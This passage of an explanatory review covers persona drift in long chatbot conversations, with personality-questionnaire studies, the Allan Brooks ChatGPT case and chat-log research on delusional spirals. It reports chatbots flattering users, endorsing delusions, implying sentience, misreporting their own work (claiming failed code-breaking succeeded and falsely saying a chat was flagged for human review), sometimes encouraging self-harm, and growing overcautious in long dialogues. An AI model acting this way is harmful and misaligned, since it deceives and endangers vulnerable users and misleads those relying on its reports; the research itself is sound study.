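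The weakness also appears in plain-text tests, which avoid that problem. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models had to respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignore its neighbours. They were nearly perfect when the neighbours called for the same response, but only 40% to 60% correct when the neighbours called for a different one. *CogBattery* (2026) reports that models doing a text version of the Stroop task answered with the distracting word in 38% of mismatched trials, compared with 4% for humans. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, though, the gap with humans narrowed from about 33 percentage points to 9. The weakness may therefore be less a fixed limit of the design than a problem that diminishes as models get larger.

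Attention decay and weak control can also operate together. *Rhea* (2025), an earlier version of the paper with the letter-r example, attributes the failure to early errors that spread through the conversation, instructions that get lost among the model's own output, and a focus that shifts toward the latest message. The evidence so far fits a combined explanation better than attention decay alone. Models can often retrieve an instruction they have stopped following, and increasing their attention to it makes them follow it somewhat better.

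### When to remind a chatbot, and of what

If drift came only from a prompt that steadily loses influence, one would expect it to worsen for as long as the conversation continued. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off. They had language models play customers with a goal, such as changing a flight, and at each round compared the model's word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which also had the original goal. Call the distance between the two D. The researchers fitted the change in D from one round to the next with a straight line:

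change in D = a + bD

When b is negative, large drifts tend to shrink and small ones tend to grow, until D settles near −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at rounds four and seven. In some cases drift resumed after a reminder. A short, noisy series can produce a negative b even if D has no tendency to return to a fixed level, so the estimate of b is less reliable than the observation that D stayed within a narrow band.

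In their September 2026 study of simulated students, Leins and colleagues also varied the timing of reminders separately from their content. In some of the 1,200 conversations, the student received reminders after rounds 4, 8 and 12. In others, the student received a reminder only when the judges' score had moved by about four points or more from its first value in that conversation.

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder brought no overall benefit. It also took more reminders, a median of four or five compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that waiting didn't help because a triggered reminder can come only after the chatbot has drifted, while a scheduled one may arrive before the drift builds up.

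The content of the reminder mattered more. The full persona description worked better than the short note to remember it, although the researchers call this advantage tentative. It was no longer statistically significant when they analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately. For moderate symptoms, the short note had no significant effect compared with no reminder.

Each reminder had a brief effect, perhaps because the software removed it from the context after one reply. On the fixed schedule, the symptom score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals in which the model had just received its full persona again, and fell by 5.2 points over the others. Some of that fall occurred at the start of the conversation, before any reminder. Giving five reminders instead of three reduced the total decline only slightly.

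The short note contained no details of the persona, yet it slowed the drift in the experiment as a whole, so the models must still have been able to find the description in the system prompt and use it. The second model, which told the student which symptoms to show, was far more successful, and this supports the same conclusion. Leins and colleagues propose that models may drift partly because they fail to apply the persona to the situation at hand, not only because they fail to retain it. They didn't measure attention, and the experiment couldn't separate the several kinds of help in the second model's advice.

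They also warn that stability isn't the same as quality. A reminder preserves an inaccurate portrayal of a student as well as an accurate one, and it would also keep a chatbot agreeing with everything its user said if the system prompt told it to.

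## Testing whether a chatbot keeps its personality

To test whether a chatbot keeps its personality, researchers gave models personality questionnaires from psychology at different points in a conversation. A short program can't check whether a chatbot is still an extrovert the way it can check whether the chatbot is still answering in French.

The best-known personality questionnaire is the Big Five Inventory. The respondent rates statements from 1 to 5, and the ratings add up to scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative feelings) and openness to experience. In a person, these scores summarise habits formed over years. If a language model's scores change, its behaviour may have changed too, or perhaps only how it fills in questionnaires.

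### Two personalities and one story

In February 2024, Frisch and Giulianelli gave each copy of GPT-3.5 one of two personality profiles. The "creative" profile was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" profile was the opposite on every trait. Each copy filled in the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire, before and after writing a personal story. In a second experiment, the only interaction between copies was a single story, written by a copy with the opposite profile, which each copy received before writing its own.

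The creative copies gave steady answers in both experiments. The analytical copies' scores rose towards the creative profile on all five traits even when the copies wrote alone, and moved less when they were shown a creative partner's story. Frisch and Giulianelli therefore describe the analytical copies as inconsistent rather than as adapting to their partners.

The creative copies had given steadier questionnaire answers, but their writing changed more than that of the analytical copies. The researchers counted words in 62 categories, such as pronouns and positive emotions, and trained a simple classifier to guess the profile from the counts. It was right 98.5% of the time for stories that the copies had written alone, but only 66% of the time for those written with a partner's story. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The creative copies had begun to use more words for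 sadness and other negative emotions, which had been typical of the analytical copies.

Some of this change may have come from the subject matter. A writer who has just read a gloomy story is likely to use gloomier words even if their character hasn't changed. Another reason for the imbalance, Frisch and Giulianelli suggest, is that they had told the analytical copies to be closed to new experience.

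Models also differ in how much they influence each other. When Ko and Geiping had pairs of newer models debate controversial topics, Claude Haiku's partners shifted towards its style, while GPT-4.1 nano easily picked up the style of whichever model it was debating. How far a chatbot drifts may therefore depend on its partner as well as on the length of the conversation.

### Opinions under pressure from a group

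A chatbot that comes to agree with its user has changed its opinion, and opinions aren't among the Big Five traits. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney tested opinions directly in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024). They gave copies of GPT-3.5 different nationalities and had them discuss survey questions about international relations in groups of five, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each copy also answered the question privately before and after the discussion. The researchers left out copies whose first answer didn't fit the survey results for their assigned country.

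When all five copies agreed at the start, 85% of them kept their private answer after a debate. A copy that began alone against four others kept its answer only 54% of the time, and when it changed, it nearly always adopted the group's answer. When all five began with different opinions, just 26% kept theirs. In experiments with people, a single ally greatly reduces the pressure to conform, but an ally didn't have this effect on the copies.

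During the discussion, many copies voiced an opinion they hadn't held before it, then returned to their original one in private. Some copies chosen to speak first changed their position as soon as they learned the participants' nationalities, before anyone else had spoken. A test that relied on private answers would have missed these changes, but a chatbot's user sees only what it says in the conversation.

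Occasionally a copy got its own nationality wrong. In one discussion, the Spanish participant introduced itself as the French one. Such errors occurred about once in 200 messages when the copies were instructed to collaborate, but much less often when they were instructed to debate and defend their views.

Most of the paper's results suggest that instructions to debate made personas more constant, although the abstract states the opposite and Ko and Geiping repeat its claim. In debates, copies took on a false nationality less often, changed their opening position less often, and were less likely to finish with an opinion that nobody had expressed (1.1% of final answers, compared with 1.64% in collaborations). Only the figures for changed private opinions are mixed.

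*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) later found conformity across various models on reasoning tasks. How much they conformed depended on the model, the size of the majority and how long the interaction lasted. A conversation with one user has no majority, so these results don't show how readily a model gives way to a single persistent person.

### Thirty-six personal questions

Choi and colleagues at Chung-Ang University in Seoul released the broadest of the early studies in December 2024. They took their conversation topics from a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Arthur Aron and others, who had people discuss 36 personal themes to create closeness between them. The themes begin with choosing a dinner guest and end with asking the other person for advice on a personal problem.

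The researchers had two copies of each of nine models talk through all 36 themes, and repeated this 20 times. The system prompt gave the copies no persona but told them to share their thoughts with a partner. After themes 12, 24 and 36, the copies filled in PsychoBench, a collection of thirteen psychological questionnaires, and another questionnaire about their friendship with the partner. Together the questionnaires contain 40 scales, from extraversion to love of money. Choi and colleagues counted a scale as stable if its score didn't change significantly between the three points.

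In a second experiment, the researchers assigned personas to GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B, two models that had drifted a great deal. "Low-influence" personas were outgoing and focused on goals, while "high-influence" personas were sensitive and empathetic. The researchers expected the high-influence personas to drift more.

| Model | Stable scales out of 40, no persona | Low-influence persona | High-influence persona |
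| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | | |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23 | | |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6 | | |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 | | |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 | | |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | | |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 | | |

Choi and colleagues conclude from these results that larger models drift more. The smallest model was the most stable in each of the three families whose model sizes are public. But drift didn't increase steadily with size, since LLaMA 405B was stable on one more scale than LLaMA 70B.

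Assigning a persona made LLaMA 405B more stable but made little difference to GPT-4o. The researchers had expected more drift with the high-influence personas, but only LLaMA showed it. The paper's discussion swaps the two persona types once for each model, so the findings given here follow its results table. LLaMA's improvement may be partly an artefact of the smaller sample. The researchers ran ten conversations for each type of persona instead of 20, and with less data a small change is less likely to be statistically significant, so more scales will appear stable.

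Choi and colleagues attribute the effect of size to the larger models' habit of inventing personal details. One medium-sized model gave a PhD as its greatest accomplishment, and a large one described trying out for the school play. In later replies, the model treats these details as facts about itself, so its persona and its answers keep changing as it invents more.

The evidence comes partly from reading the conversations and partly from a program that sorted the replies into topics. Two of the ten main topics for small models consisted of statements about being an AI. The medium and large models had no such topic. Words like "I've" were common in the large models' topics but absent from the small models' topics.

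The account fits the finding by Robinette and colleagues that models imitate their own earlier replies, but nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to remove the invented details from a transcript and give the questionnaires again. An invented life could also make a model more consistent, by giving it a biography to stick to.

A simpler explanation for the small models' stability is that a model has little personality for a questionnaire to measure changes in if it keeps replying that it is an AI without feelings or memories. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the small models tended to explain the themes instead of taking part in the conversation. But the small models didn't always refuse to take part. In one typical reply, a small model said it often rehearsed phone calls, especially before a job interview.

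The timing of the questionnaires is a serious problem for testing whether a model keeps its default assistant persona. Theme 11 asks each partner to tell its life story, and the first questionnaire comes after theme 12. By then, a large model may already have switched from answering as an assistant to answering as a person with a childhood. The study has no measurement from before the conversation, so it can't detect this change, which is arguably the most important one. A small model that kept calling itself an AI was keeping its default persona, but the stability count doesn't capture this.

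Some of the changes counted as drift may also have been what the themes were meant to produce. Six of the 40 scales measure how the model rates its friendship with its partner. All six were stable in LLaMA 8B but changed in the 70B and 405B models. These scales come closest to the 2025 reports of chatbots that spoke like confidants. But Aron's themes were designed to bring people closer, so friendship ratings should change by the end if the themes work as intended. Choi and colleagues didn't analyse how individual scores rose or fell, so their count doesn't show that the larger models grew more attached.

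Even a small change could count as drift. The appendix gives a statistic for each scale, which is around 0.55 for LLaMA 70B's friendship scales but below 0.02 for many other scales that counted as drifting. The appendix labels this statistic Q, but a true Q that small couldn't be significant, so the numbers are probably Kendall's W, a measure of effect size between 0 and 1. A model with only five stable scales may therefore have changed only slightly on most of the others.

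### Whether the answers reflect behaviour

Choi and colleagues gave the model the questionnaire in a new prompt instead of adding it to the end of the conversation. They included the transcript, told the model that its name was "assistant" and asked it to answer in light of the conversation. The scores may therefore show how the model describes a character in a transcript, which isn't necessarily how it would act in the next round.

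*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between models' answers about themselves and their behaviour. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model talked to a partner that asked simple questions and offered no opinions. At three points in the conversation, the model rated its own symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 36, and three other language models rated the symptoms visible in its messages.

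With the high-symptom persona, the models' ratings of themselves rose by 0.2 points between the first and last measurement, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5. With the moderate persona, self-ratings didn't change and observers' ratings fell by 2.4. The models kept describing themselves as their instructions did, but their symptoms became less visible. The observers' ratings of the high-symptom persona fell most for GPT-5.1, by 5.5 points, and least for Claude, by 1.6.

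The gap was even larger in models with no persona. In a separate test, where each model wrote a single account of a workday, these models rated their own ADHD symptoms at an average of 14.7 out of 36. Observers who read the accounts saw few signs of ADHD and rated the models at 2.2.

Observers' ratings can also be wrong, especially when the observers are language models. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five psychologists rate 20 of the written accounts, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the three models. But the models agreed less with one another as the conversations went on, so the later ratings, on which the finding of drift depends, are the least certain.

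The self-ratings probably stayed stable because a direct question leads the model back to the persona description in its system prompt, just as Han's test led GPT-4o back to earlier instructions by asking it to repeat them. A model with no assigned persona has no such description to use, which may be why answers changed so much more in the study by Choi and colleagues. Behaviour can therefore drift while self-ratings stay stable. A change in self-ratings doesn't prove that behaviour has drifted either, since the analytical copies' answers in the 2024 story experiment shifted after they had merely written a story alone.

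Tests of behaviour do find drift in assigned personas over much longer conversations. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models' knowledge, style and consistency in character all declined, more steeply when the dialogue had a practical goal than when it was about the persona. In the dialogues about the persona, overcautious replies also became more common. Overcaution makes a model less useful, but it is the opposite of the weakened safeguards that OpenAI described in 2025.

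A personality questionnaire can give consistent results for a model without being a good guide to what that model will do. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) tested 100 personas on eight models before and after imagined life events, and the changes in their Big Five scores held up when the researchers repeated the test or reworded the prompts. But how well those changes matched the personas' decisions in concrete scenarios varied from model to model. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) proposes checking the questionnaire each time by comparing a persona's answers with its choices in scenarios and its free-form replies.

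Even a valid personality test would miss much of what went wrong in 2025. The agreeableness scale measures friendliness and compassion, but a chatbot can be friendly and still tell a user that his mathematical discovery isn't real. None of the 40 scales that Choi and colleagues used measures whether a model accepts a false claim.

Some newer tests ask the model questions but judge how it replies instead of adding up its ratings of itself. *ContextEcho* (2026) interrupts long programming sessions with fixed questions about the model's identity, experiences, preferences and relationships, and about itself as a coder. Another model, which isn't told how far into the session each question came, scores the replies from 0 to 3 for how much they sound like an assistant. This tests the default persona, which Lu and colleagues measured inside the model. Of the 23 models, 22 drifted less across all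 25 questions than on the five about coding, so the choice of questions affects how much drift a test finds.

Conversations with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are closer to the situations reported in 2025. According to *RealCompanion* (2026), ANCHOR, a 2026 benchmark by Venkit and colleagues, tests for persona drift and collapse in 2,008 conversations. It covers 27 personas and varies the conversation schedule and how the companion's memory works. Researchers can vary such things systematically in simulations, but simulations can't show how a companion behaves with someone who has come to depend on it. *RealCompanion* uses real conversations, and 65 of its test questions concern whether the companion stayed the same.

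## Reports and chat logs from real users

The evidence about people whose conversations with a chatbot went wrong varies widely in quality. Outsiders have read one man's transcript closely, and researchers have coded the chat logs of 19 users message by message. The evidence for most other cases comes from interviews with journalists or allegations in lawsuits.

### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, already used ChatGPT for recipes and other everyday questions. On 6 May 2025, after his son showed him a video about pi, he asked the chatbot to explain the number. Hill and Freedman reported in the *New York Times* that he spent 300 hours in the conversation over the next 21 days. They counted more than 5,000 exchanges, compared with eight rounds in the 2024 drift test. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, over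 nine-tenths of the text.

ChatGPT's tone changed on the first day. Brooks remarked that current methods for modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, considers that reply the point where ChatGPT moved from fairly accurate answers to flattery. Around midnight, eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci.

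If Toner is right, the change took hours, and the remaining twenty days built on it. But her reading is a judgment rather than a measurement. Brooks had also moved from asking a factual question to speculating, which gave the chatbot something to flatter.

The belief then grew in steps. Five days in, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after a butler his friends joked he would have one day. Lawrence told him that their mathematical framework could help in fields from logistics to cryptography. When he asked for proof, it wrote programs to break standard encryption. They made little headway, but it claimed that they had worked. Broken encryption would endanger the whole internet, so at the chatbot's urging Brooks wrote to security professionals and government agencies. Almost nobody answered. Lawrence said that the findings were too serious for a reply, and that a national security agency was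 probably watching him.

Brooks kept doubting the discovery and asked for reassurance more than fifty times. Near the end he asked whether it had all been a hallucination, and ChatGPT answered, "The work is sound." He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT again, it conceded after a long exchange.

ChatGPT's next replies were also false. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until shortly before, studied the transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). When Brooks said that someone had to report the conversation to OpenAI, ChatGPT claimed to have flagged it for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot can't do this. ChatGPT no longer defended the mathematics, but it was still telling Brooks what he wanted to hear.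 When Brooks wrote to OpenAI himself, its support staff first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the company had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could detect excessive validation, but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety process.

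Hill and Freedman ran the closest thing to an experiment on this case. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and had them answer Brooks's next message. Wherever the excerpt began, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

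Fewer than ten rounds in which a chatbot had already accepted the story were enough for a model to go along with it, without a million words of history. Gemini rejected the same story when Brooks presented it in a new conversation, which suggests the earlier replies made the difference. But Brooks had asked Gemini for a verdict, in his own words, and the newspaper didn't report testing the models on the same message without the history.

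Clinicians disagree about Brooks's state of mind. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, was significant. Brooks, who had used it regularly for decades, disputes that it played a role. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Some of his friends, who had mostly heard about the discovery from him, also came to believe in it.

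Brooks is now suing OpenAI, so he has a stake in how people understand his case, which appears in a California court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The transcript reduces that problem because it shows what the chatbot said without relying on his memory.

### Cases known mainly from the press

In June 2025 Hill had reported on Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York who also had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. Longreads quotes ChatGPT telling him that the world "wasn't built for you" but "to contain you". According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, he came to believe after weeks of conversation that he was living in a simulation.

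Alex Taylor, by contrast, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. Nolan recounts, from reporting by *Rolling Stone*, that in April 2025 Taylor came to believe he had met a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had murdered her. When he told ChatGPT that he planned violence, its first replies appeared to encourage him. Its safety filters activated only after these replies, and it then urged him to seek help, whereas the safeguards in OpenAI's hotline example weakened over time. Police shot and killed Taylor the same day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

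Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues compared 17 cases that the press described in detail between April and June 2025. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), they found three themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment. Some of the cases began with ordinary practical use and ended in a consuming fixation, as Brooks's did. The cases illustrate what a spiral looks like, but because journalists choose striking stories, they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary use turns into one.

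### Nineteen users' chat logs

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, present what they believe is the first in-depth study of such cases to use the conversations themselves. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who had experienced psychological harm, or from those users' families. Some logs came through a survey and others through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Of the messages whose model was known, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o.

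The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot implies that it is sentient". They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes, and 9 for the codes about harm and a few others. To check the results, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves without seeing Gemini's scores. Their judgments matched Gemini's 78% of the time, but agreement varied widely between codes.

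| Code | Average share of each user's or chatbot's messages | Matches that human raters confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
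| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figures for sentience and romance look sound, but the one for grand significance is probably much too high. Moore and colleagues also report that chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. Besides flattery at the expense of truth, that category includes restating what the user has said, which a chatbot might do in any conversation. The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show how unusual these rates are.

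Some users in the logs tried to preserve a chatbot's persona, which is nearly the opposite of instruction drift. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another. Six of the 19 logs contained rituals of some kind, and Moore and colleagues describe users who performed them to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. These users were in effect assigning the chatbot a persona and repeating it, much as researchers repeat a system prompt to prevent drift. The chatbot still departed from its default assistant persona, but because the user kept asking it to, not because an instruction was losing its effect.

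### Long conversations as cause and effect

Although the longest conversation in the logs ran to 5,067 messages, the median was 14, or about seven rounds, slightly shorter than the 2024 drift test. A delusional spiral can thus extend over hundreds of separate conversations. Since February 2025, a memory feature has allowed ChatGPT to draw on earlier conversations, so, as Toner points out, a new chat may not really be a fresh start.

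Moore and colleagues tested which messages went along with longer conversations. For each code they fitted the equation

log(R) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂F

Here R is the number of messages left in the conversation, C is 1 if the current message matches the code and 0 if it doesn't, and F is the fraction of the conversation already past. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it continued more than 50% longer.

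The equation can't establish that such messages prolong conversations. Halfway through any conversation, half the messages are left, so two messages at the same relative position can differ in R only if their conversations differ in total length. The result therefore shows only that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it, and suggest that safeguards may weaken over many rounds. Comparing the rate of such claims early and late in the same conversations would test for that weakening.

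A long conversation can also be a symptom of a user's mental state. Vasan counted the long hours Brooks spent talking to ChatGPT, without enough food or sleep, among the signs of mania. Someone in a manic state may write to a chatbot through the night no matter how it responds, producing a very long and very strange transcript. This is only one possible reading of Brooks's case, but researchers can't rule it out for any user from the logs, which include no diagnoses or other mental health records.

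### Who keeps a delusion going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in the same users' logs to estimate who influenced whom. They treated every message that endorsed a delusion as a push towards further delusional messages. The push fades with time, and new ones add to what remains of the old. For a chatbot's message, the model is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

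where z₁ is what remains of the pushes from the chatbot's own earlier messages, z₂ is what remains of those from the user's, and each β says how strongly they count. A second equation does the same for the user's messages.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in messages by the one influenced | Average influence on the log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
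| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect almost vanished within a few messages. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on average. An increase of 1.09 in the log-odds roughly triples the odds that a message endorses a delusion. Chatbots and users were influenced by their own earlier messages with similar strength and half-life. Most of the gap between their averages probably arises because the chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often, in 28.6% of messages compared with 15.3% for users, which gave the effects more chance to accumulate.

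When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the data significantly worse. This is evidence against the view that these chatbots merely echoed beliefs that would have developed anyway, but it isn't proof, because one message can help predict another without causing it. If a conversation stays on a delusional topic for an hour, the chatbot's messages will tend to resemble one another even if the earlier ones don't influence the later ones. The labels may add to this similarity, since the model that assigned them was also given the three preceding messages. An experiment could test whether the influence is causal, but the researchers consider it unethical to induce delusions in people.

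The result agrees with Robinette and colleagues' finding that models imitate their own earlier lapses, and with the newspaper's test of Claude and Gemini. Mehta and colleagues warn that making models more consistent could backfire, because a chatbot that stays consistent with a delusional reply keeps the delusion going. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

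These findings come from a small and closely connected group of people. Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for putting them in touch with participants, and Jared Moore had commented on Brooks's transcript for the *New York Times*. Every participant reported harm. Nobody can calculate how much a long conversation raises the risk without logs from people who talked to a chatbot for just as long and were not harmed.

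### How common such conversations are

OpenAI has data on all its users. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* puts weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people.

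The estimate could be far too high or far too low. OpenAI warns that a search for something so rare inevitably flags some people by mistake. If one user in 10,000 is in such a state, and a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it would flag about ten people by mistake for each one it correctly identified. On the other hand, the figure covers only emergencies in a single week. It may leave out people with one isolated false belief, which OpenAI classes as a less severe sign, and more people would qualify over a year.

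OpenAI also expects the numbers to change as its methods improve. It notes that its categories overlap, so one person may count in both this category and the one for suicide risk. Adler has cautioned that AI companies are more likely to publish analyses that make them look good.

Even with an exact count, researchers wouldn't know how many of these people became ill because of ChatGPT. Any large population includes some people with psychosis or mania, and some of them use chatbots. To measure the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to know how often the same symptoms arise in similar people who don't use chatbots.

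### Suicide cases and the order of events

The lawsuits over suicides mostly concern how the chatbot responded to a person in crisis, whereas in the delusion cases it endorsed a false belief. The two failures can overlap. One of the 19 users in the chat-log study came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

Across those logs, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The 9.9% figure is uncertain because human raters confirmed that label for only three of the ten messages they checked.

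The best-known suit concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. According to the summary of the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. The allegations don't centre on a delusion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the legal claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

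The case is ongoing. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge joined it with a dozen others, including Brooks's, to be handled together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general and four more individual plaintiffs sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states' examples of harm include the encouragement of delusions as well as suicide.

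Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old whom Moore and colleagues mention alongside Raine, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters. His mother sued the company later that year. Li and colleagues and Frisch and Giulianelli had released their drift studies earlier in February 2024, well before the wave of cases reported in 2025 but after Setzer began using the chatbot in 2023.

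## Later experiments with simulated vulnerable users

Simulated users let researchers compare how a conversation goes when the chatbot answers differently. Chat logs can't show this because nobody can rerun a real person's conversation with one thing changed. Researchers have a language model play someone who is lonely, distressed or deluded, or they replay messages that a real person wrote, and then record how different chatbots answer.

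Two early tests with simulated vulnerable users appeared in 2025. *The Psychogenic Machine* used 16 short scripted conversations in which a delusion develops. Spiral-Bench, a test by Sam Paech described in The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, had the model Kimi K2 play a trusting, easily influenced user in 30 chats. Both tests kept the number of turns fixed, so they are better suited to comparing models than to measuring the effect of conversation length. Experiments in 2026 examined the models' internal workings and began to separate the effects of length and content.

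### Finding the assistant inside the model

In January 2026 Lu and colleagues published a way to measure the default assistant persona from a model's internal activity. As a model writes, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These numbers vary with the character the model is playing. The researchers used this to find what distinguishes the default assistant from other characters in three open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

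1. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. With five system prompts per role and 240 questions, this gave 1,200 answers for each role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer differently.
2. Another model checked the answers, and the researchers dropped those that didn't express the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
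3. They collected another 1,200 answers in which the model behaved normally, and averaged those activations too.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the default assistant's vector. The result is a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis.

A reply's position on the axis is

position = ⟨h, v⟩

where v is the axis and h is the average activation over the reply's tokens. The brackets mean that each number in h is multiplied by the matching number in v and the products are added up. A high value means that the model's internal state resembles the default assistant's, and a low value means that it is closer to the other characters'.

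Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so the researchers checked whether this one was meaningful. They left out the default assistant and looked for the direction in which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from dramatic or fantastical characters, such as tricksters and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants. When they added the default assistant, it lay almost at the consultants' end.

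Pushing a model's activations along the axis also changed its behaviour. When Qwen was playing an economist and the researchers asked where it came from, it normally said that an Alibaba laboratory had developed it. After a push away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. This resembles the spiritual language in some of the cases reported in the press, but a chatbot's user can change its activations only through what they write.

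### Which conversations moved the models

To see whether ordinary conversation could have the same effect, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in separate sets of conversations. The four kinds of conversation were coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, the researchers created five user characters with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 rounds. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

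The tested models drifted only slightly in the coding and writing conversations but moved far from the assistant end of the axis in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened with all three models, whichever model played the user.

None of the tested models had a system prompt, so attention decay can't explain this drift. Length alone can't explain it either, since the models stayed close to their default persona through coding conversations of up to 15 rounds.

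Lu and colleagues then converted each user message into an embedding and used it to predict the position of the model's next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest user message, not on its previous position.

Models drifted from their assistant persona when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature or describe their experience, asked for writing in a particular voice, or revealed emotional pain. They stayed close to that persona when users asked for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation.

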